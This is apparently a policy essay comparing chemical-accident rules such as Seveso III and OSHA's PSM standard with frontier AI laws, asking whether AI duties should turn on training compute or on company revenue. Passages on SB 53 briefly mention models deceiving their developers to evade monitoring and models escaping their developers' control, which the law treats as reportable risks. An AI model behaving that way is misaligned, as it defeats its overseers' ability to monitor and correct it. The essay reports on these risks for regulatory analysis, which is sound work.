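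Smaller deliveries involve a different trade-off, because each one requires a lorry journey and someone to connect and disconnect a hose. A hypothetical plant that uses 52,000 pounds of chlorine a year could receive 4,000 pounds every four weeks, which puts it above the PSM threshold, or 1,000 pounds every week, which keeps it below. In this example, the tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing everything in it when full, and a hose leaks in 1 of every 10,000 deliveries.

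| Expected loss per year (lb) | 13 deliveries of 4,000 lb | 52 deliveries of 1,000 lb |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tank failure | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Hose leaks of 50 lb each | 0.065 | 0.26 |
| Total | 0.465 | 0.36 |
| Total if each hose leak is 100 lb | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Weekly deliveries are safer if a hose leak releases 50 pounds and more dangerous if it releases 100. In both cases, they make the worst possible accident at the plant smaller. The table omits the risk on the road, where four times as many lorries pass people's houses. Part of the risk can therefore move from a regulated tank to a vehicle that Seveso III does not cover.

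Substitution can remove the hazard altogether. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Blue Plains wastewater plant in Washington switched from chlorine gas, which arrived in railway tank cars, to liquid bleach. A leak of bleach cannot send a poisonous cloud across the city. Bleach still has to be made from chlorine, but a few large factories can do that under the full rules, perhaps far from a city. The new substance may also bring a reactive hazard of its own. In 2016 a delivery of sulphuric acid went into a bleach tank at a plant in Atchison, Kansas. The two chemicals, neither of which was on OSHA's PSM list, produced a chlorine cloud that led more than 140 people to seek medical attention.

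Splitting stock between sites that are far enough apart reduces the largest possible release at any one site. It also puts more neighbourhoods at risk of an accident, though a smaller one, and usually adds transport. If the second site is next door and belongs to someone else, as in Rouen, the quantity counted towards the legal threshold falls, but a fire can be as large as before.

There is little direct evidence on firms that left the US program. In *Preventing Toxic Terrorism*, a survey for the Center for American Progress, Orum (2006) looked for facilities that had deregistered or reported a smaller hazard. He found 284 in 47 states that had switched to less dangerous chemicals or processes, or moved to safer locations. Most had spent less than $1 million, so many exits involved a real and affordable reduction in hazard. But because Orum set out to find such cases, the survey can't be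 used to estimate what share of all departures they made up. He also measured how many people lived within reach of a worst-case release, not how many accidents happened afterwards.

The register shrank from about 15,000 facilities in the late 1990s to fewer than 12,000 in 2024, when the EPA amended the program. Some of the facilities that left had found safer methods, while others had closed, merged or cut their stock to just below the threshold. Researchers would have to track these facilities after they left to measure the effect on safety, but the program's accident records stop covering them when they leave.

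### Have the regimes reduced accidents?

The European Commission presents its accident figures for 2019 to 2022 as evidence that Seveso III contributes significantly to keeping major accidents rare. It reports an average of 22 a year, compared with fewer than 30 a year from 2005 to 2022. The figure of 22 appears to come from dividing all 87 database entries by four, but only 62 of these were major accidents by the directive's criteria, and most of the rest were near misses. Counting only the 62 gives an average of 15.5 major accidents a year, or roughly one for every 700 establishments.

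Even the corrected figure is weak evidence of a trend. The database has 24 major accidents for 2021 and only six for 2022. Countries typically take between six months and two years to report an accident, and the Commission counted only published reports, so reporting delays probably explain some of the fall. The data on harm are also inconsistent. The Commission gives a total of 40 deaths over the four years in its text, but the annual figures in its chart add up to 24.

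The larger difficulty is that the Commission has no comparison group. Accidents could have become rarer between 2005 and 2022 because of the directive, or because of better equipment, stricter insurers or the closure of old plants. The French figures show that the trend also depends on the measure. Recorded accidents at licensed sites rose by about a third, from 827 in 2016 to 1,112 in 2018, while deaths in them fell from nine to five. The rise may reflect better reporting, and there were too few deaths for the fall to mean much.

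The same problem is central to an American dispute over the EPA's Risk Management Program. The EPA has pointed to a fall in accidents under the program between 2014 and 2023 as a sign that its rules were sufficient before it tightened them in 2024. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that these data predate the main provisions of the 2024 rule, and that there were still 335 reportable accidents with off-site effects.

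The objection is right that the decline in accidents can't show what the 2024 rule would have added. The decline is also poor evidence that the older rules worked. The program's prevention duties barely changed in practice during those ten years, so they don't easily explain the drop unless firms were slowly getting better at complying. The number of registered facilities also fell, which would reduce the accident count by itself.

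A stronger study would compare sites just above a threshold with similar sites just below it. But regulators collect much less information about the sites below, and firms partly choose which side to be on, so the careful ones may have reduced their stocks to drop below the threshold. Reclassification offers a better experiment. When a change in the labelling rules brings a site into Seveso without any change in its stock, as happened to Lubrizol in 2009, the operator has not chosen to be above the threshold. Researchers could compare the accident records of many such sites with those of similar sites that the change did not affect.

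Until someone does this, the case for the regimes rests mostly on an understanding of how accidents happen. Major accidents have repeatedly followed failures that the rules address, such as the unassessed bypass pipe at Flixborough, and firms that look for these failures probably prevent some of them. The size of the effect is unknown. OSHA's 80% figure was a forecast made before the standard took effect, and ten years later the Chemical Safety Board concluded that the available data were not enough to establish even how often reactive accidents happened.

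### Revisions in late 2026

No current effort in the United States or the European Union looks likely to change the lists or thresholds soon. OSHA began revising the PSM standard with a small-business consultation in May 2016 and now lists the revision among its long-term actions. According to Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*, OSHA does not expect to take any new step on such items within 12 months. Ammonium nitrate is still not on the PSM list, and the standard still contains the retail exemption.

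The EPA is moving faster, toward lighter duties. In February 2026 it proposed amending the 2024 rule in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The proposal would mainly change the duties of covered sites, including third-party audits and studies of safer technology, rather than the quantities that bring a site into the program. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) describes it as a substantial deregulation that would bring the program closer to OSHA's standard. Several of the affected duties are due to begin in May 2027. The rule was still a proposal in August 2026, and the EPA had expected to publish a final version late in the year, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

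The European Commission names battery and hydrogen storage as critical concerns in the move away from fossil fuels, along with accidents caused by floods, storms and extreme heat. Annex I has thresholds for hydrogen and no entry for batteries, but the Commission's 2025 report proposes no change to the annex. The Commission plans instead to enforce the existing directive, simplify national reporting and share lessons between governments. It has six cases open against member states that it believes have not written the directive correctly into national law. *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026) reports that the Commission marked the accident's fiftieth anniversary in July 2026 by citing Rouen and a 2021 explosion in Leverkusen as reasons to remain vigilant. The Commission promised to keep the framework "fit for purpose" (AgenSIR, *Seveso disaster*) but gave no date for a revision.

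## Do AI laws look at the model or at the company?

The EU's AI Act bases its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on the model, whatever the size of the company that trained it. The three American states with frontier AI laws also start from the model, but they reserve most duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In those states, a startup with no revenue can train the same model as a large firm and have far fewer duties. OSHA refused to give small chemical firms this kind of exemption.

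### The laws in late 2026

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Model trigger | Company trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million revenue, for most duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million revenue, for most duties |
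| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million revenue, for the heavier duties |

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models in capability or impact. It presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The extra duties are to test the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

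The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a summary of the criteria from Bommasani and colleagues. The Commission may consider the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy use of training, test results and the model's reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the compute threshold misses. The EU can therefore add such models one at a time, whereas lowering a Seveso quantity takes new legislation. But the Commission or the panel first has to learn that the model exists.

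The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the US states that have enacted frontier AI laws. California was first, with the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

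New York began with a different company test. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had passed 10^26 FLOP and spent more than $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the result as a copy of California's two tiers.

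The amendment replaced a test of a developer's spending with a test of its revenue. The December text would have fully covered a startup that had spent $200 million training one model and sold nothing, but the final law puts that startup in the lower tier. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

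Illinois adopted the same two figures in July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its law also requires third-party audits from 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). California considered an audit requirement but dropped it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also bases safety duties on training compute and leaves the threshold to a presidential decree.

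### Three proposals before Congress

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its duties, including audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, would have varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since published a revised version.

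Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what their main duties apply to:

- Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before it could release an advanced model. This duty applies to each model separately.
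- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any internal or external use. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and what resources go into developing them. These limits apply to a company's research as a whole.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models and would set no binding federal safety standards.

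It is not yet clear whether the three federal proposals would exempt small developers. Hashim and colleagues give no compute, revenue or spending figure for any of them. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), gives no figure either and refers only to frontier models and frontier labs. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so if Congress set no revenue test, a startup could owe full federal duties while remaining exempt from most of the state ones.

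The federal government is also acting without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. They describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

### How California came to count revenue

State Senator Scott Wiener's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047 of 2024, originally relied on training compute alone. Critics objected that as computing became cheaper, the bill would eventually cover many models far from the frontier. As Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, a later amendment restricted the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million in computing to train. Both tests applied to the model, regardless of the developer's revenue.

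Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones might be at least as dangerous. He then set up the working group that produced the California report.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, asked much less of developers. The committee wrote an earlier analysis of it, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 16 July 2025. At that point the bill applied to any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

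By early September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, opposed it, and several other business associations opposed it unless it was amended.

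The September amendments also added a lower tier. The committee's July proposal imposed duties only on large developers, so a company with revenue below $100 million would have had none. The September text imposed some duties on every frontier developer and the rest only on those with revenue above $500 million. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue therefore gained some duties, while one with $300 million lost most of those it would have had under the July proposal.

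The legislators also made the definitions harder to change. The July version would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer every year, with a preference for simple tests that a company could apply before training and outsiders could verify. The Attorney General could not have extended the definition to poorly funded developers or those well behind the frontier. If such developers became a substantial source of catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to propose a remedy to the Legislature.

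In the final law, the California Department of Technology only makes recommendations, and the Legislature decides. In its first report, due by 1 January 2027, the department may suggest replacing compute or revenue with other criteria, including a model's capabilities.

### What smaller developers still have to do

Every frontier developer has these duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue:

- When it releases a frontier model, it publishes a short report that gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.
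- It reports critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models.
- It may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers or violations of the law.

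A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year. Its reports on new models must summarise the risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators in them. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and give employees a way to report dangers anonymously.

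Smaller developers are exempt mainly from work that a company would do before an accident. They must still report incidents, but mostly only after harm has occurred, for example when someone dies or is injured because a developer lost control of a model. Even if no harm has occurred, they must report a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The equivalent in chemical law would be to require a small upper-tier site to report explosions but not to write a safety report.

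Internal use is an even larger gap, because the short report is due only when a developer releases a model. A developer below $500 million that uses a powerful model only for its own research or trading does not have to publish anything about it.

SB 53 also defines the catastrophic risks it is meant to prevent without regard to the developer's revenue. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

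SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. SB 1047 would have based some penalties on the model, at up to 10% of its computing cost for a first offence, or up to $20 million for a training run that cost $200 million.

### The case for a company trigger

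In July 2025, while the Legislature was still debating SB 53, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier AI law to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year. They leave open how strict the duties should be, from simple disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear power plants.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Soon after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A rule based on compute would probably have missed it, whether or not it was dangerous, while a rule based on OpenAI's spending would have covered the company throughout. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that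 legislators without technical training will find it easier to follow which companies are in the industry than how those companies train models.

A company trigger also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. If a law requires a safety report for every new model, officials and lawyers have to decide which of these changes are large enough to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found in the systems it was training, storing or using. It would also have to report major decisions between those dates, whether or not it called the result a new model.

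Another argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, which a foreign government could steal and use to train powerful models of its own. A poorly vetted employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Managers could quietly abolish an internal check on their decisions. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons is combined with a much weaker model that does. Neither might seem alarming under a law that assesses each model separately.

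Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the developer of a widely used AI system more like a bank than a drugmaker, because the system needs continuous monitoring. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, but a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next. American law therefore regulates many financial institutions as companies and drugs as products.

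This argument supports duties that cover the whole company, but it does not show that the trigger must be a property of the company. A chemical tank also becomes dangerous if the operator neglects it, and Seveso III requires the operator to manage the whole establishment safely, but the trigger is still the quantity in the tank. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that AI law could work this way. They suggest that a law could apply to any developer that had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP and regulate the developer's security, staff and governance as well as its models. They call this a possible intermediate step towards a full company trigger.

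SB 53 largely follows this design. A company becomes a frontier developer with one training run above the compute threshold, and a large frontier developer's framework must cover its security, internal use of models and governance. Since a law with a compute trigger can address stolen secrets and careless staff, the case for a spending trigger depends mainly on the other arguments.

Finally, a high spending threshold spares startups, so compliance costs are less likely to push small companies out of the market. It also lets the government concentrate its few technical experts on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. Scarce inspectors were also a concern with OSHA, and the shortage matters more in AI if supervision requires expertise that hardly anyone in government has.

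Ball and Ramakrishnan also predicted that states might measure compute differently, so that a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. So far, the three states with frontier AI laws have chosen the same compute and revenue figures. They could still disagree over what to count, such as the compute used to generate artificial training data.

### Split companies and dangerous models behind the frontier

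A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries, each just below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this. Labour law can treat related businesses as one employer, banking law takes common control into account, and courts can hold responsible owners who use a separate company as a front. They also argue that there are so few frontier developers that an attempt to split one up would be obvious.

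The reply is convincing for companies with a common owner, since SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue together and OSHA treats neighbouring land held by affiliated employers as one site. It is less convincing for independent companies that work together under a contract. A large firm could pay a startup to train a model and then license the model, without either company owning the other.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread until models well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon. The companies that train those models might spend far less than $1 billion a year. They concede that a company trigger might then be inadequate, but argue that it would still be necessary because the most advanced models would pose risks of their own, such as more sophisticated deception during training.

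Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no "very good answer" for the models behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms developed the dangerous ones, legislators could write a second company-based law for those firms, though they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against attacks, partly with the help of frontier models.

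A spending trigger suits a law meant to uncover new risks at a few leading companies. It works much less well for a law meant to cover every model that could help kill many people, because such a model may cost far less to train than the threshold.

### Is a model safer if a small company trained it?

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, criticised the revenue test while the Legislature was considering SB 53. In *More on SB 53*, Chilson (2025) wrote that a model of 10^26 FLOP "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". He argued that if legislators are worried about what a model can do, its developer's revenue should not matter.

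Commenters had told OSHA much the same about chemicals in 1990, but they wanted small firms to be covered, and Chilson did not. He thought that the risks were small, that SB 53 would do little to reduce them and that its costs outweighed its benefits for companies of every size. He argued that the exemption contradicts the law's own purpose, and legislators could remove the contradiction by covering every company or none. He attributed the revenue test to political compromise but acknowledged a practical case for it, since compliance is expensive and a law without an exemption might protect established companies from new competitors.

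The Legislature recognised the problem too. Chilson quotes its finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. He advises companies that rely on the exemption to expect it to shrink or disappear.

The Legislature's finding suggests a better defence of the exemption than the cost of compliance. Companies with the most capable models usually sell access to them, so revenue may be a rough sign of which developers are at the frontier. A company with revenue below $500 million that has just passed 10^26 FLOP may well be behind the frontier, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used nearly ten times that much compute, according to *New York Times* figures. Legislators could therefore leave small companies exempt for now because those companies do not yet have the most dangerous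 models. This defence fails if a well-funded company trains a frontier model before it has anything to sell, or if models behind the frontier are already dangerous enough to warrant safety duties.

Chilson also objects that a threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it, as the French rule at 50 employees did, and that fewer challengers may grow large enough to compete with the leaders. Another objection is that a threshold favours large customers that can buy from an exempt supplier instead of doing the regulated work themselves.

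Chilson also pointed out that SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. If one of them trained its own frontier model, it would immediately owe the full set of duties. Chilson expected few of them to try, because licensing a model is much cheaper.

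A company that licenses a model may not always be outside the law. Chilson argued that a company that fine-tunes another developer's model has no duties, because the law counts only the computation that company itself has used. A reader replied under his post that the bill counts the original training run along with any later fine-tuning. If the reader is right, a retailer could become a large frontier developer by making a small change to a large model. Chilson's reading fits the definition of a frontier developer better, but the sentence about fine-tuning is open to dispute.

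### Revenue, headcount and spending

In many industries, a company with high revenue also has many employees and large costs. An AI company can have huge costs without the other two, because investors may pay for years of research before it sells anything, and a small team can direct thousands of chips. Suppose three companies have each trained one model slightly above 10^26 FLOP:

| | New AI laboratory | Software company | Bank |
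|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Employees | 150 | 900 | 60,000 |
| Revenue last year | $0 | $700 million | $30 billion |
| AI research spending per year | $3 billion | $150 million | $200 million |
| Over 250 employees? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Over $500 million revenue? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Over $1 billion AI spending? | Yes | No | No |

The revenue and headcount tests cover the bank and the software company but leave out the laboratory, which does by far the most AI research. The spending test covers only the laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a law could apply to companies that meet any one of several tests. A law that applied to companies with either high revenue or high AI spending would cover all three.

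None of the enacted laws uses headcount, and there is little reason to. Headcount is a rough guide to how many people a company could assign to compliance, but a very poor guide to the models it can train.

A revenue test is much easier to administer than one based on the model. Companies already calculate revenue for their accounts and taxes, and a developer knows on 1 January which tier it will be in for the year. Revenue also indicates whether the company can afford compliance staff. But it can be misleading about AI. A company that lets anyone download its model for free may earn nothing from it, even though it cannot take the model back if someone discovers a dangerous capability. Revenue tests can also be misreported. The news report *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as covering models that generate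 more than $500 million a year, but the test applies to the developer's revenue.

Spending on AI research is closer to the activity that creates the risk. Because Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause includes planned spending, it could cover the laboratory before its first training run. Deciding which costs count is difficult. A company may use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions, and could classify more of the cost as customer service to stay below the limit. Private companies don't usually publish such figures, so a regulator would need access to their accounts.

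A spending threshold also becomes outdated. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $1 billion spent entirely on computing would pay for about 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. If the price of computing halved, the same amount would pay for about 28, so companies could train more or larger models without reaching the threshold. Falling prices have the opposite effect on a fixed compute threshold, because more companies can afford to pass it. Ball and Ramakrishnan may be right that a company trigger needs fewer updates, but legislators would still have to revise the dollar amount.

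### One model, two developers

Suppose a startup with 80 employees and no revenue trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The computing power costs about $77 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The startup spends $300 million of investors' money on AI research that year. A large firm that has $40 billion in revenue and spends $5 billion on AI research trains an identical model. Both release their models in the EU and the three American states on 1 March 2027.

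| Law or proposal | Startup | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties, unless it shows that its model is an exception | The same |
| California SB 53 | Short report on release, incident reports, truthful statements, protection for whistleblowers | The same, plus a safety framework, risk assessments and reports on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Lower tier | Upper tier, including a published safety framework |
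| Illinois SB 315 | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Not covered | Covered |

The EU treats the two developers the same because their models are alike. The states give them different duties, and a $1 billion spending trigger would exempt the startup entirely. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered neither developer's model, since each cost less than $100 million to train. New York's original RAISE Act would also have excluded the startup for the same reason. The table omits the federal proposals because their summaries give no thresholds.

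The startup's legal duties can change even if its model doesn't. Suppose the model brings in $2 billion by the end of 2027. Because the state laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, the startup becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. By then, customers will have used the model for ten months without California requiring the startup to publish a risk assessment. If the large firm instead buys the startup in June 2027, the two become affiliates, and the startup could enter the upper tier at once.

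The large firm could also license the startup's model for all its products instead of training its own. The startup is the developer and has no revenue from the previous year, so it remains in the lower tier through 2027. The large firm has the revenue but has not trained a frontier model. Unless a court decided that it had "initiated the training" by commissioning the work, neither company would owe California's upper-tier duties. Similarly, Lubrizol's goods in the warehouse next door at Rouen did not count toward its Seveso total because another company controlled the building.

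## Does training compute work like tonnes of a dangerous substance?

Training compute resembles tonnage in that a company can work out the figure before anything dangerous exists, which matters to regulators. But ten tonnes of chlorine is a quantity of the dangerous substance itself, while 10^26 FLOP is the amount of computation used to make a model. A chemical law built the same way would cover a tank according to the electricity used to make the chlorine in it. That law would work as long as every factory needed about the same electricity per tonne, but it would start to fail once one factory learned to make chlorine with a tenth of the electricity.

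### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, but they prefer it to risk estimates, capability tests and user numbers because it is easier to measure and available earlier. The firm that supplies the chips can also check how much compute a developer uses without learning its trade secrets.

The link from compute to danger has several steps. Researchers have found regular statistical relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts test data. Models that predict better tend to be able to do more, including harmful things such as automated hacking. People also use them more widely and rely on them more, so their failures matter more.

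Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. With the same methods, using less compute produces a weaker model, so a developer that stays below the threshold reduces the hazard, just as a waterworks does by keeping less chlorine. And because compute costs money, the threshold spares small developers without a separate revenue test.

Some proponents want a compute threshold so that regulators know which powerful models are coming and developers spend enough on understanding them. The threshold could also trigger precautions, provided that developers may drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

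The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to calculate the figure. One starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is their top speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed they achieve. The other works for some large language models and starts from the model:

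C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Developers make this estimate before the main training run and have two weeks to notify the Commission if the model will pass 10^25. The estimate may be up to 30% out, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 could end up slightly over the threshold.

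An inspector can measure a chlorine tank on any day, but a finished model does not show how much compute went into it, so a regulator needs the training records. Epoch AI often has to estimate compute from a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22, though these were probably below that level.

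### How well compute predicts ability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that training compute explains 32% of the variation in performance among language models. Differences between developers explain 14 to 34%, depending on which models the analysis includes, and 32 to 47% is specific to the individual model. Compute is still a strong predictor, and a regulator can know little else about a model before it exists. But the same amount of compute can produce quite different models, while a tonne of chlorine is equally hazardous whichever company holds it.

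Training compute even ranks some models in the wrong order of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, on which the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap of about a year's progress, although GPT-5 used less training compute according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 2.47. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and that training o4-mini probably took less than 10^25, the EU's threshold. If so, the threshold would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o4-mini, even though o4-mini scored higher. That higher overall score does not mean o4-mini was better in every subject.

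Like o1, o4-mini is a reasoning model, and the compute it uses to work out each answer does not count as training compute. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The same model can also do better if its user lets it reason for longer.

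Seveso III takes account of conditions that affect a hazard. For example, it sets a much lower threshold for a flammable liquid above its boiling point. The compute thresholds in the AI Act and the American state laws do not change with how long a model reasons.

The gap between compute and ability may have been partly temporary. Epoch AI attributed GPT-5's low compute figure to OpenAI's choice to focus on refining a smaller model, and predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute. The *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction, and Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index in September 2026. One model is weak evidence, but compute seems more useful for finding candidates for the most capable model than for concluding that a smaller model is harmless.

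### How fast a threshold goes out of date

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3, released in 2020, although the two models used the same amount of training compute. Over those years developers found better data and training methods, so they needed less compute for the same ability.

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls k-fold every year, then a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take this much after t years:

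C(t) = C₀ / k^t

The time until it needs only a tenth as much is:

t = ln 10 / ln k

At k = 3, this gives 2.303 / 1.099, or 2.1 years. The table shows how much the answer depends on k.

| k | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed in two years for what takes 10^26 now |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 1 year | 10^24 |
| 50 | 7 months | 4 × 10^22 |

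A tonne of chlorine does not become more dangerous over time in this way. If its danger tripled every year (k = 3), one tonne would be as dangerous after 2.1 years as ten tonnes had been, and a ten-tonne threshold would miss most of the tanks it was meant to cover. European legislators halved chlorine's upper threshold between 1982 and 1996, although chlorine had not become more poisonous.

The best current estimate of k is about 10, but it is very uncertain. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, gave that as his best guess for all training compute, including refinements after pre-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. An earlier study he co-wrote, which covered pre-training up to 2023, put k at about 3. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine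 Intelligence Research Institute, looks for the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. Its median result is 16, and its weighted average is the 60 in the title.

These estimates rest on few models, and a single pair can distort them. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed for the same performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

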